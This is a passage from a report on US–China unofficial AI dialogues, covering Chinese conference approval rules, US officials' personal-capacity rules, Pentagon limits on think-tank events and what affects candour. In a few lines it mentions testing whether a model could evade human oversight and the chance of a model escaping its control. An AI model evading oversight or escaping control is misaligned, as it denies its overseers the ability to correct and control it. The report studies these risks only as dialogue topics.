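What the participant will say also matters. The lawyers list AI researchers among the people who need particular care, and advise companies to check whether even oral communication could transfer controlled technology abroad. Guest and colleagues recommend that dialogues discourage technical specifics and focus on conceptual questions, mainly so that nobody learns how to build more powerful AI. Sending this guideline with the invitation could also make it easier for an employer to approve.

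### Holding the meeting in China

A foreign organiser who wants to meet in China normally works with a Chinese host, who has to obtain conference approval even for a small meeting. Tsinghua University's approval procedure, *国际会议正式报批管理*, covers any seminar or forum that a Tsinghua unit hosts with participants from two or more countries. The unit may not promise to hold the event until it has approval.

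At Peking University, the host department's party and foreign-affairs heads first check the proposal for scholarship, ideology and secrecy. A research office then reviews the academic side, the party's propaganda department countersigns, and a university leader approves. The application finally goes to the education ministry, which issues the permit. The ministry rules behind this process date from 2006, and Changzhou University's *常州大学国际会议管理办法（试行）* still relied on them in January 2025.

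A meeting's subject and guests can raise the level of approval it needs. China University of Mining and Technology's *在华举办国际会议管理办法的实施细则*, which restates the education ministry's rules, requires State Council approval for conferences on China's core interests or important international issues. The education ministry must consult the foreign ministry or another ministry in writing if the subject or a guest is sensitive, and American and European legislators are given as examples of sensitive guests. Military AI could easily count as a sensitive subject.

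Former officials can also complicate approval. Tsinghua classifies a conference as "major" if a former foreign vice-minister attends, which would presumably include a former US undersecretary of defense such as Colin Kahl. At Peking University's School of International Studies, *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019) goes further and in principle excludes serving foreign officials, military personnel and former politicians. A host can request an exception, and would need one for any Track 1.5 meeting because such meetings include serving officials.

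Technical meetings have an easier route to approval. Sun Yat-sen University's *国际会议申报指南* (2020) lets natural-science conferences with fewer than 30 foreign guests and no sensitive questions skip the annual forecast and apply three months ahead. A workshop on testing AI models might qualify, but one on AI and nuclear weapons would not. The easier route is a good reason to keep political topics out of a technical meeting, but it doesn't justify presenting a political meeting as technical, since Order No. 841 makes whoever issues an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy.

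Foreign think tanks and foundations also come under China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017. They can open an office in China, which requires a Chinese supervisory body and registration with the police. For a one-off event they can instead work with a Chinese partner, such as a public university, which obtains the necessary approvals and files the activity with the police at least 15 days before it starts. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under other rules, so an American university may face less paperwork than an American think tank for the same workshop. Public accounts of the AI dialogues do not mention whether anyone made such a filing.

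Zhang found that Chinese scholars now also need approval to attend events in China that foreigners organise, so organisers cannot avoid the requirement by hiring a hotel room and inviting scholars privately.

### A meeting in June 2027

Suppose an American think tank plans a two-day dialogue on AI and crisis management for 14–15 June 2027. It wants a Shanghai professor to attend and is choosing between holding it in Singapore and at Peking University's School of International Studies. The table applies the Shanghai university's travel rules to the Singapore option and Peking University's conference rules to the Peking University option. Dates marked "assumed" are illustrative because the published rules give no duration for those steps.

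| Date | Singapore | Peking University |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | | Host submits next year's conference plan |
| 14 December 2026 | | Host gives the school the agenda, proposed guests and their biographies |
| End of December 2026 | Professor's department includes the trip in its annual plan | |
| 14 January 2027 | | Host files the online application, if the meeting counts as major |
| 19 March 2027 | Think tank sends the invitation letter (assumed) | |
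| 14 April 2027 | | Education ministry issues the permit (assumed), and preparations can begin |
| 18 April 2027 | Professor's last day to apply | |
| 19–23 April 2027 | University posts the trip internally (assumed) | |
| 14 May 2027 | City approves the trip (assumed) | Foreign guests apply for visas (assumed) |
| 30 May 2027 | | Chinese partner's last day to file with the police, if the 2017 law applies |
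| 13 June 2027 | Professor flies out | Foreign guests arrive |

If the meeting is in Singapore, the think tank has about three months between its letter and the meeting, as long as the trip was included in the annual plan. A meeting in Beijing requires a plan nine months ahead and an agenda six months ahead, and the professor may also need their university's permission to attend. Nobody outside the government seems to know the timetable for an engineer from DeepSeek in either city.

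### How clearance shapes a meeting

Clearance requirements affect who attends even when no one is refused. Some scholars never apply. Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Zhang cites, says Chinese academics are especially reluctant to join international debates on politically sensitive subjects, and that foreign contacts do not count in their career evaluations. Others may give up after applying once. Jia Qingguo, a former dean at Peking University, complained in a 2021 proposal to China's annual political meetings that some institutions let staff meet the same foreigner no more than twice a year, and only with a colleague present. Zhang treats these accounts as anecdotes, but such a limit would seriously hinder a dialogue that depends on the same people meeting repeatedly.

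The people who get clearance to attend are probably more senior, better connected and more cautious than the field as a whole. Since 2026 they have probably also been less likely to work at the companies that build the most advanced Chinese models. The largest companies were already absent from the Geneva talks in 2023, so clearance is not the only reason companies are missing.

The long lead times also mean that organisers must settle the subject early. A host who filed an agenda the previous winter for a May 2026 meeting could not have mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model. Tsinghua has a procedure for changing a conference after approval, but using it means more paperwork for the host. Organisers can make room for new topics by filing a broad but accurate title and keeping one session for recent developments.

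Clearance may interest a foreign participant mainly because it suggests that the Chinese state tolerates the exchange. If the education ministry has approved the agenda and the foreign ministry has commented on it, some officials already know what the meeting is about and may want to hear the results. An American organiser who only sends a notice to Washington cannot assume the same of officials there.

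How much an approval reveals depends on who gave it. Approval from a university office that checked the budget and flight dates shows only that the office saw no reason to refuse. Even the foreign ministry's consent does not mean that the ministry wrote the participant's remarks or will adopt the proposals.

The same approval makes the speaker and everyone who signed it accountable at home. The Shanghai university's rules hold the head of department responsible for checking the traveller's identity, the purpose of the trip and the security risks, and the traveller has to report on the trip afterwards. A careless remark can therefore hurt a colleague who was not there. Chen Wenling, of the China Centre for International Economic Exchanges, has called for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" for what academics say abroad, which suggests that they cannot make mistakes safely now.

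Chinese participants may also be unsure exactly what they are allowed to discuss. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, argues that the legal definition of a state secret is so broad and vague that it can inhibit discussion even at scientific conferences. An organiser cannot remove this risk, but can send the questions early enough for participants to check what they can say, and avoid pressing them in front of colleagues for answers that nobody at home has cleared.

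## Officials in the room: personal capacity and observer status

On paper, a professor who gets permission to attend a dialogue speaks for nobody else. When a serving official attends, the other participants also need to know whether the official is speaking for the government. Officials usually attend in a personal capacity, but American government rules use this phrase more narrowly than most organisers do, which can cause trouble for officials who accept an invitation.

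### Personal capacity under US rules

The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised on 2 September, contains the most detailed American rules on outside speaking. Employees act in an official capacity when they do their jobs or represent the department, and in a personal capacity when they speak as private individuals. Speech in a personal capacity can still be on a subject "of Departmental concern", which includes current foreign policy and anything likely to affect foreign relations. The subject of a US–China meeting on AI would almost always qualify.

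Suppose a think tank invites a State Department desk officer to an AI dialogue in Singapore in a personal capacity. The officer first consults a supervisor and the public affairs officer in their own bureau. The Bureau of Global Public Affairs then does the final review and has up to eight working days for a planned appearance and five for talking points. The review may take longer if another agency, such as the Defense Department, has an interest in the subject. The officer may not make commitments to the organisers until Global Public Affairs confirms in writing that the review is over.

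The reviewers mainly check for classified and other protected information and give the department time to prepare for any consequences. In rare cases the head of the bureau can prohibit the appearance. But a completed review does not count as approval, and the department can still discipline the officer for what they say. Organisers sometimes make similar no-objection requests, but the officer's request is compulsory and gives them very little protection.

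If the department sends the same officer to Singapore as part of the job, the officer does need approval, and the officer's bureau has to explain how taking part would serve the department's interests. The officer's public remarks must fit US policy and may not promote "a personal point of view". If these rules apply to Track 1.5 meetings, an official who travels on government time and money is barred from much of what makes such meetings worthwhile.

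It is not obvious that the review rules apply to closed talks. They exempt exchanges between governments and cover communications meant for "an audience that includes members of the public." A closed room of professors and company staff probably counts as such an audience, although nobody outside will hear the discussion. If an employee taking part in a personal capacity disagrees with the reviewers about whether the rules apply, the reviewers decide.

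Organisers usually take "personal capacity" to mean that an official's remarks do not commit the government. In this sense, an official could attend in a personal capacity while on duty, with the department paying for the flight. US ethics rules are stricter and have no such middle category. According to Federal News Network, ethics officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told staff that "there is no in-between, no 'professional' capacity category." An organiser should ask American officials whether they are coming on duty or as private people, because writing "personal capacity" on the programme does not settle it.

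Some officials cannot attend in a personal capacity. The State Department generally does not recognise a personal capacity for chiefs of mission, the diplomats who run its embassies, when they discuss foreign policy concerning the country where they serve. The US ambassador in Beijing therefore could not join an AI dialogue with Chinese experts as a private citizen. Diplomats on fellowships funded by the department also go through the official review when they speak about foreign policy, even if they work at a think tank and attend under its name.

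### Name plates, participant lists and the opening statement

*Teaching, speaking, and writing*, an ethics regulation in the eCFR that covers the whole executive branch, limits how officials may use their titles in outside activities. They may give their post as one of several biographical details, with no more prominence than the others. For example, if a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation employee speaks to a bankers' association in a private capacity, the host may mention the speaker's employer but must also mention other relevant biographical details.

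A name plate has no room for several biographical details, so it is safest to show only the name. The official's current post can go in the biographical notes, next to their education and earlier jobs. The participant list can add "attending in a personal capacity". The regulation makes an exception for ranks and forms of address, so a name plate may include "Ambassador" or "General", although this reminds participants who employs the person.

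Defense Department staff who give their title when speaking about the department's policies must add a disclaimer, unless the department has authorised them to present its position. According to the text on FindLaw, the disclaimer must state that the views are the speaker's own and "do not necessarily represent the views of DoD or its components". The State Department requires something similar.

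The chair can make one statement for all the officials at the start of a dialogue: "Some participants hold government posts. They are speaking for themselves today, and nothing they say commits their governments." The Chatham House Rule is not enough, because it does not settle whether a remark was an official offer.

Under the eCFR text, an organiser can usually pay for a career official's flights and hotel when the official comes to speak privately. For senior political appointees, the regulation treats these expenses as compensation, which they may not accept if the talk relates to their duties. A talk counts as related if the host invited the official mainly because of their position. In the regulation's example, a corporation invites a new cabinet-level official to Aspen "in their personal capacity", and the official has to refuse the offer to cover travel. A think tank could easily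 make the same mistake by offering to pay for an assistant secretary's trip to its AI dialogue.

Officials who attend in a personal capacity keep most of their duties. They must protect classified information, may not prepare their remarks on government time and may not claim to represent their department. But these rules don't stop them from listening on their employer's behalf, and USIP recommends that they take what they learn back to their agencies. Personal capacity therefore restricts what officials may say at the meeting much more than what the government can learn from it.

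### The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific

The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) has relied on participation in a personal capacity for more than thirty years. Ten policy institutes from countries including Indonesia, Japan, Australia and the United States founded it. They wanted a process "of a non-governmental nature", but supporters spent eight months discussing the idea with government officials and security analysts before agreeing to establish the council in June 1993, according to CSCAP.

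The charter, which CSCAP (1995) amended two years later, describes a forum for "scholars, officials, and others in their private capacities". Each country or territory takes part through a member committee, which officials may join as members on the same terms. The council also exists to make policy recommendations to intergovernmental bodies, so its founders did not intend it to be remote from governments.

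The charter does little to separate the officials' two roles. It does not limit the number of officials on a committee, require the committee to identify them or prescribe a statement at the start of meetings. The steering committee, which runs the council, has one representative from each member committee. Someone who fills their country's only seat may find it hard to act as a private person, regardless of how the charter describes them.

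CSCAP had 20 member committees and around 1,000 individual members by 2015, according to *Securing the Asia-Pacific* (Wan, 2015), a report from its conference in Mongolia. Participants included academics and officials from the United States, China, Russia and North Korea. Wan still calls CSCAP a Track II dialogue. So does RSIS, a school in Singapore, in *Assessing Track-2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2010), its description of a book that assesses CSCAP. Under the definitions used here, CSCAP's meetings are Track 1.5 whenever serving officials take part. RSIS credits CSCAP with contributing to official Track I discussions.

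Scholars therefore do not describe the council as cleanly separate from governments, and such overlap is common in the field. Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that participants in unofficial talks range from people with no connection to official life to serving officials, and that such talks cannot replace official contact between states.

It is harder to establish whether officials at CSCAP really spoke as private people. Researchers would have to compare what the same officials said there and in official meetings, and both are usually closed. The council's long life suggests that rival governments could tolerate officials attending in a private capacity, but it is much weaker evidence that those officials felt free to depart from policy.

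### Is personal capacity a fiction?

Even when officials attend in a personal capacity, other participants remember who employs them. If a State Department officer suggests that the United States and China should warn each other about AI accidents, the Chinese participants will wonder whether someone in Washington asked the officer to try out the idea. Organisers encourage such speculation by often inviting officials because of their posts.

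The US government does not fully believe in the separation either. The State Department tells its reviewers of private talks on foreign policy to consider the risk that people will attribute the views to the department despite the disclaimer. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official said that members of opposition groups attended a Track 1.5 meeting on Syria "not in their so-called official capacity, but more in their personal capacities". The words "so-called" and "more" suggest that the two capacities were hard to separate.

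Defenders of the practice can accept all of this, because personal capacity only requires the participants to agree on how they will use what they hear. Nobody has to believe that the officials have set their jobs aside. The Chinese participants may conclude that Washington is open to a warning system, but they may not quote the officer in the next official talks as if the United States had offered one, or complain of bad faith if it never does. Lawyers do something similar when they negotiate a settlement "without prejudice". Each side knows that the other's client probably authorised the offer, but neither can normally use it in court.

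The fiction that officials speak in a personal capacity seems to remove the commitment from a remark but leave the information in it, which officials can use to decide what is worth proposing formally. But it only works if the government could credibly say the next day that the remark was not its position. That is plausible for a desk officer at a closed meeting, but much less so for a minister or anyone whose speech appears in the state media that evening.

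The fiction that officials speak in a personal capacity also protects governments better than it protects the officials. A Chinese participant may treat an American officer's remark as personal, while the officer's own department disciplines the officer for it.

### Observers, opening speakers and separate meetings

Governments can also send observers, who do not join the discussion. The government then hears the conversation first-hand, and its official makes no remarks that it might have to disown, though participants may be more guarded with an official taking notes.

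Observers are sometimes allowed to speak. At CSCAP, they may take part in general meetings and working groups if the chairs invite them. An organiser should therefore tell observers in advance whether they can speak. CSCAP's steering committee may also close a session and ask observers to leave, and AI dialogues could do the same. For instance, officials might listen to a session on how to test models, then leave before participants discuss what their governments would accept in a crisis.

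American officials face the same paperwork whether or not they speak at an event. The State Department counts "presence" as an appearance, and the Marine Corps applies its approval rules to "mere attendance".

An official who only opens or closes the meeting can speak openly for the government. An opening speech shows participants that the government tolerates the meeting, and they can then talk without the official present. But if a minister opens by setting out the national position, participants from that country may hesitate to contradict it afterwards. An official who comes only at the end avoids this problem, although participants may tailor their conclusions to the official.

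Officials can also meet the group separately, usually in their own building, as Chinese officials did with the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. They attend in their official capacity and the group's discussion stays private, but they hear only what the group has decided to tell them. This is probably the best option for senior officials, because hardly anyone would believe they were speaking in a personal capacity. Attending in a personal capacity suits lower-ranking officials, who know the details and can be wrong without causing an incident.

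### The August 2026 dialogue in Beijing

The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, less than a month before the two governments resumed official talks on AI. The Asia Society and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party hosted it. They launched the series in October 2023, according to China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026). About 40 people attended. The theme was "constructive strategic stability", a phrase Presidents Xi and Trump had agreed on in May to describe the relationship.

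Liu Haixing, who now heads the International Department, gave the keynote speech. He called on the two countries to reject zero-sum thinking and make their competition a healthy race, not a "gladiatorial contest".

AI was one of many subjects on the day's agenda. Participants called for more cooperation on AI, trade, healthcare, food security and contacts between local governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon, told China Daily that there were "many things with AI that we can agree on", and gave the protection of children as an example. The Chinese reports mention no concrete proposal on AI. Zhou Mi, one of the Chinese scholars they quote, hoped the discussion would lay the groundwork for later cooperation.

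The most senior official contact happened outside the dialogue. On 24 August the American delegates met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. Xinhua's *China's top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026) reports that the Americans agreed the two countries should "guard against risks such as those posed by artificial intelligence".

It is less clear whether any serving American official took part. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing as attendees discuss constructive*, begins by saying that the event brought together "government officials, scholars and business representatives from both countries". But Feng then lists officials only on the Chinese side, from government departments and local governments, and describes the Americans as "figures from US strategic and business circles". Xinhua's list makes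 the same distinction. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026), which appeared earlier that day, describes the Americans as representatives of organisations including the Asia Society.

China Daily quotes four Americans:

- John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees
- Christopher Nixon Cox, a board member of the Richard Nixon Foundation
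- Craig Allen, a former president of the US-China Business Council, now affiliated with the Asia Society
- Sean Stein, the business council's current president

The newspaper does not list a government post for any of them. The Chinese reports do not name every participant, so someone from the American embassy could have observed without being named. But Chinese state media would have had good reason to mention a serving American official, because it would have made the event look more important. Most likely no serving American official took part, and Feng's first sentence is loosely worded.

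If so, only the Chinese side had officials in the room. Chinese officials heard the American views directly and could question the people who held them. Officials in Washington could learn what was said only after the participants came home and someone asked them. Listeners could take Liu's words as the party's position, but Thornton could offer only his own opinion, and no one in the room could tell the Chinese officials whether Washington agreed with it.

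The press coverage obscured this imbalance. Xinhua's headline describes a dialogue between "China" and "U.S.", and its report of the meeting with Wang attributes the Americans' remarks to "the U.S. side". A reader could easily think the US government had agreed to something. This did little harm in August, because the Americans mostly endorsed language that Trump had already accepted. If they had discussed chip export controls or a system for reporting AI incidents, the same wording could have suggested a change in American policy.

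The Americans also gained an audience with one of China's most powerful politicians, which they were unlikely to get at a meeting of scholars. The US government could learn from the exchange without being responsible for it. The talks planned for New York in 2017 had a similar imbalance, with serving North Korean officials due to meet retired American ones, and former officials still wanted to attend.

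An organiser who expects officials from only one country can agree with the host beforehand that any public statement will refer to "American participants" rather than "the U.S. side". The organiser can also offer the U.S. embassy an observer's seat so that the U.S. government can hear the discussion, though the embassy may decline. The host could limit its most senior officials to the opening session, so that the people who stay for the discussion are closer in standing.

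### The Pentagon's restrictions since 2025

Since July 2025 the US Defense Department has made it harder for its staff to attend events at think tanks, which organise many of the AI dialogues with China. That month it withdrew its officials from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference, and began reviewing its participation in all think-tank events (Bertuca, 2025, *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events after pulling officials from Aspen*). The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events* described the department's participation as halted "for now". The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said its public affairs office would vet every event to avoid lending the department's "name and credibility" to organisations opposed to the administration's values.

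A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 15 September 2025 turned the review into lasting rules. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the department would favour events with "broad audiences" and hosts that behave professionally, even if they disagree with the department. Private dialogues keep their audiences small on purpose, so an official who wants to attend one would have to argue that it is worth the time for other reasons.

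The military services then wrote their own procedures. The U.S. Marine Corps' *IMPLEMENTATION OF DEPARTMENT OF THE NAVY GUIDANCE ON MARINE CORPS PERSONNEL PARTICIPATION* (2025) covers marines and civilian staff who attend an outside event in their official capacity. A colonel needs approval from the first general or senior civilian executive in the chain of command, and a three-star general needs it from the director of the Marine Corps Staff. The request must state the type of host, the other participants if known, and whether the meeting follows the Chatham House rule. An organiser who promises to keep the guest list confidential should therefore warn the other participants that their names may be recorded in a Pentagon file.

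In practice the rules have not amounted to a complete ban. In January 2026 the Navy issued a message, *EXTERNAL ENGAGEMENTS APPROVAL FOR THE 38th ANNUAL SURFACE NAVY ASSOCIATION* (2026), on approval for a single annual gathering. The Washington Times (2026) reported that top officials had attended some think-tank events by April, although the vetting continued. But in late February the department had ended nearly two dozen fellowships for senior officers, including those at Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Both institutions run dialogues with China that cover AI, so they lost serving officers who could have explained the military's concerns to their researchers.

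The restrictions were still in force in late November 2026 and had become tighter for Canada. *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026) describes a classified memo from Hegseth that limits conferences and think-tank events with Canadian personnel. *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (Gillies, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, as saying that officials were being asked "to get permission before they come in and do think tanks". He did not expect much to change, since the administration had already barred Pentagon officials from the Halifax International Security Forum, where he was speaking.

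None of the published rules mentions dialogues with China. But if attending a conference in Canada needs special permission, a mid-level officer may not think it worth asking to spend two days with Chinese experts on military AI. This could especially affect the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which deal with AI in national security and would benefit from people who know how the Pentagon buys and tests AI systems.

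The Marine Corps order covers only official attendance, which seems to leave room for an officer to attend on leave as a private person. Organisers should not encourage this without advice from the officer's ethics office, since the officer would bear the risk if a superior disagreed with that reading. The order's exemption for events the department hosts is more useful, because American participants can still go to the Pentagon before and after a dialogue if someone there is willing to invite them.

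## How official involvement changes what participants say

When the Pentagon keeps its staff away from think-tank events, an AI dialogue loses people who know what the military is doing now, but the remaining participants may speak more freely. Organisers who want both knowledge and candour first need to understand why people hold back, because they can remove some of the reasons but do little about others.

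### Why participants hold back

In the simplest case, a government tells participants what to say. Since 1994, North Korea has taken part in events of CSCAP, the Asia-Pacific security council described in the previous section, through an institute under its foreign ministry. Ballbach, who has organised talks with North Koreans and interviewed other organisers, found in *Socialization on a Second Track* (2020) that the North Korean delegates gave only official positions on the nuclear dispute and offered no new ideas.

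Other countries are less strict, but the pattern is similar. In a 2003 chapter that RSIS reprinted in its book on CSCAP, Brian Job of the University of British Columbia wrote that some countries send only government employees and expect them to defend policy. One active participant told Job that officials who begin with "this is my personal view" always go on to give the party line, and that "it causes some confusion" when one doesn't.

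Participants without instructions may still worry that a colleague will report what they say. The Chatham House Rule, which forbids naming speakers, gives weak protection because nobody can check what a delegate tells a ministry at home. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, written for donors, suggests warning participants that some people they talk to may pass everything on to their governments. That warning is about the other side, but a compatriot is probably more inhibiting, since the participant's own government controls their job and passport. There is little direct evidence for this, but people who fear being reported have good reason not to say so publicly.

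People can hold back to protect their careers even if nobody reports them. Job found that participants in virtually every country in the region depended on government funding, which left them vulnerable whenever a new minister had other priorities. An American scholar who hopes for a post in the next administration has a similar reason to be careful. Organisers add to the pressure if they keep inviting the same people, as critics of the Asian dialogues complained, because participants may avoid saying anything that could jeopardise their next invitation.

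Participants also fear that others will take their words as a commitment. George Shultz, US secretary of state under President Reagan, wrote in a foreword quoted by Global Brief that he was often "somewhat leery" of Track II because he worried it would "confuse others as to where the United States stood". A former official who knows that officials in Washington think this way will probably hedge. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand that some of them have little influence over their own institutions. Otherwise, trust may suffer when an institution does the opposite of what its employee said at the meeting.

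This fear is strongest for serving officials. Ballbach writes that no one expects them to stray far from official positions, even in a private capacity, although he thinks the format still allows some candour.

### Topics that could give away secrets

Some participants have a duty to keep information secret. In AI talks, these include company staff as well as officials, because companies build many of the most advanced models.

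*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two kinds of leak. Participants could pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, which the brief calls proliferation. They could also reveal, against their government's wishes, how capable their own country's systems already are, which it calls "unintended capabilities disclosure".

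Capabilities disclosure is hard to avoid because it can happen by accident. If participants discuss which research areas their companies are investing in, they may show what the companies can already do. Someone may also reveal a secret on purpose to build trust. A rival could use the information to attack a weak point, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess what the other side can do. It is less clear whether disclosure would make companies race harder. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which it increases the danger, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead makes a developer much more likely to win.

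Even safety research can be sensitive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to control, and therefore more useful to anyone who wants to use it for an attack.

Guest and Williams list topics that they think carry a low risk of either kind of leak, including:

- how developers carry out risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
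- what countries have learned from regulating AI, and which risks need international agreement
- "red lines" that no developer should cross
- how to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to other countries
- the ways in which an accident or misuse could lead to catastrophe
- safety methods that do little to make models more capable, such as detecting unusual behaviour
- how to test whether a model could evade human oversight

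With such a list, participants don't have to check every sentence against their employer's rules. But the list can't keep capabilities out of the conversation entirely. If a company researcher explains how to test whether a model could evade oversight, someone will want to know whether any of the company's models could. Declining to answer also reveals something if the same researcher answered freely the year before.

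The 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues adds that it may help to avoid discussing military uses of AI, because people often treat national security as a contest that only one side can win. The advice suits a dialogue about accidents, but Brookings and Tsinghua can't follow it because military AI is the subject of their talks.

Guest and Williams think AI developers might be wary of sending employees who could reveal what the company has achieved internally. If a developer didn't send such an employee, the other participants would not hear even what the employee was free to discuss.

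### What officials add

A serving official may know things that a professor who left government three years ago does not, such as which office now handles AI incidents or why the last proposal failed. According to Ballbach, outside experts in European talks with North Korea asked probing questions that officials from the main parties could then answer, and several of those officials said the meetings were useful.

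Company staff also bring current knowledge. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), discussed how industry can contribute first-hand experience to Track II. One of the guests ran the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute.

Officials can also correct mistakes. Founders Pledge warns that participants may exaggerate, for instance about military capabilities, and recommends that organisers ask for evidence and tell policymakers when they get none. An official may recognise a false claim immediately. But if the truth is secret, the official has to keep quiet, and others may take the silence for agreement. Officials are therefore more useful for correcting errors about public matters that outsiders often misunderstand, such as how a ministry makes decisions.

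Participants have more reason to work out a practical proposal if someone in the room can act on it. In May 2017 the North Korean diplomat Choe Son-hui met Joseph Yun, the US special representative for North Korea, during a Track 1.5 meeting in Oslo. Less than three months earlier, Washington had withdrawn its approval for Choe's visit to New York. By Ballbach's account, their conversation led to further contacts in June and eventually to the release of Otto Warmbier, an American student in North Korean custody. The case shows why it can be worth having officials at a meeting, but it is weak evidence that they make discussion franker, because Choe and Yun were by then conducting official business.

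### The autonomy dilemma

The political scientist Herman Kraft called this trade-off the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 article on Southeast Asia, which RSIS reprinted with a postscript from 2009. Kraft argued that close ties to government give unofficial groups privileged information and direct influence on policy. But in his view, the groups have to stay on good terms with officials to keep those ties, so they become less critical and their analysis gets worse.

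His main case was ASEAN-ISIS, a network, founded in 1984, of think tanks in the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It benefited from being close to governments. From 1993 its members met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year, and their advice helped create the ASEAN Regional Forum, an official body for security talks.

The drawbacks became visible in 1997, when Hun Sen led a coup in Cambodia shortly before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some members of the network drafted a statement criticising the coup. Others objected that it would break ASEAN's principle of not interfering in its members' affairs, and the network never released it. Kraft presents this as a sign that the network had become too entangled with governments, since some of its newer members were government agencies.

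However, some foreign ministers received the draft. The network's closeness to governments kept the criticism from the public, but not from everyone who could act on it. An organiser who mainly wants to inform governments may find this acceptable.

Kraft describes a case from CSCAP that is harder to excuse. A main reason for founding the council was to create a safe place to talk with China about regional security, including Taiwan. China agreed to join only if CSCAP never discussed Taiwan and never admitted a Taiwanese committee. The other members accepted, so even participants who were willing to raise the subject could not.

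Keeping away from governments has its own drawback. Kraft also studied meetings of activists and non-governmental organisations, which he called Track 3. Their participants could speak their minds but lacked an audience able and willing to act on what they said. Carolina Hernandez, a leading figure in ASEAN-ISIS, proposed bringing the activists together with the think tanks, and Kraft supported the idea. ASEAN-ISIS later organised the ASEAN People's Assembly, where about 350 leaders of non-governmental and grassroots organisations met with a few senior officials.

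Kraft predicted in 2000 that unofficial talks would stop being a source of policy ideas if they kept moving closer to governments. In a 2009 postscript, he reported that China's representatives had presented conditions that November for letting Taiwanese scholars attend CSCAP's general conference, including a list of approved names. But he also noted that official meetings of the ASEAN Regional Forum were by then giving prominence to some CSCAP reports, notably those on preventive diplomacy and weapons of mass destruction. Kraft concluded that Track II might have to live with the dilemma.

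Other scholars have mostly accepted the idea without testing it. Job used it in 2003 and added the point about funding. In 2009 Job and Avery Poole reported an apparent sevenfold increase in Track II events in the region after 1999, so closeness to government evidently didn't stop people from meeting. But the number of meetings is weak evidence of how independent they were.

### One question at six levels of involvement

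The following example is invented and set in early 2026, before the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A Chinese scholar asks a former Pentagon official, now at an American think tank, "If a laboratory lost control of a model, would your government tell ours?" Only the US government's involvement changes from row to row.

| Washington's involvement | Likely answer | What it reveals | What it conceals |
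|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | "I doubt it. The company would call its lawyers, and the White House would worry that you'd use it against us." | Her honest guess, with reasons | Any plans made since she left office |
| Informed | "Probably not at first, but I don't know what the plan is now." | The same guess | Her reasons, which she'd rather not have repeated in Washington |
| Consulted | "It might depend on how sure they were. What would you do about a false alarm?" | A problem that worries officials | That officials raised it with her before the meeting |
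| Observing | "There would be strong reasons to tell you if the danger could cross borders." | An argument she is happy to make in front of an embassy official | Her doubt that it would happen |
| Attending in personal capacity | A State Department officer answers for her: "Speaking for myself, I'd hope so. Today it would have to go through the embassy, which is slow." | How things work now | Whether the department agrees, and anything classified |
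| Instructing participants | "I think Washington would tell you if Beijing promised to do the same." | A condition the government might accept | Who wrote the answer, and whether she believes it |

As Washington gets more involved, the Chinese scholar hears less of what the American really thinks. The answer Washington told her to give is the least candid, but it may be the most valuable because it hints at a deal. The scholar can only use the hint if they guess that it came from Washington. If they mistake it for her private opinion, they may ignore it. They may also mistake her private opinion for a message and report an offer that Washington never made.

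Having an embassy official observe silently is probably the worst arrangement in this example, because the official makes the scholar more careful and contributes nothing. If the official can answer questions of fact, the scholar can at least ask who would make the call.

The wording of the question also matters. "Would your government tell ours?" sounds like a request for a promise, so a nervous participant can more easily answer "What might stop them from telling us?", which calls for analysis. Since September 2026, an official could also avoid the original question by pointing to the planned incident channel, so it would now be better to ask what counts as an incident.

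An employee of an AI company might refuse to answer at every one of the six levels, because even a hypothetical answer could suggest whether the company has a model that might escape its control.

### Evidence from AI talks and from comparisons

Most of the evidence on candour in AI dialogues comes from participants, who have reason to think the dialogues worthwhile. Samm Sacks, a technology scholar who joined several discussions in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people there can discuss sensitive issues more candidly and don't feel the need to reach a consensus that would become public. This suggests that candour depends partly on what a meeting has to produce, as well as on who attends. The ASEAN-ISIS members fell out over Cambodia when they had to agree on a public text. The International Dialogues on AI Safety publish joint statements, so their participants may face similar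 pressure towards the end of a session.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, told NPR that for the first time he was hearing Chinese participants admit that they were "not at parity" in some areas but say that AI was too important not to discuss. Conceding a weakness to a rival looks candid, but the concession also fits Beijing's public complaint that American export controls are holding China back, so officials at home may not have minded it.

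Guest and colleagues expected closer government ties to limit what Chinese participants could say. They are probably right, but they wrote in the same month as the first International Dialogue, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect since.

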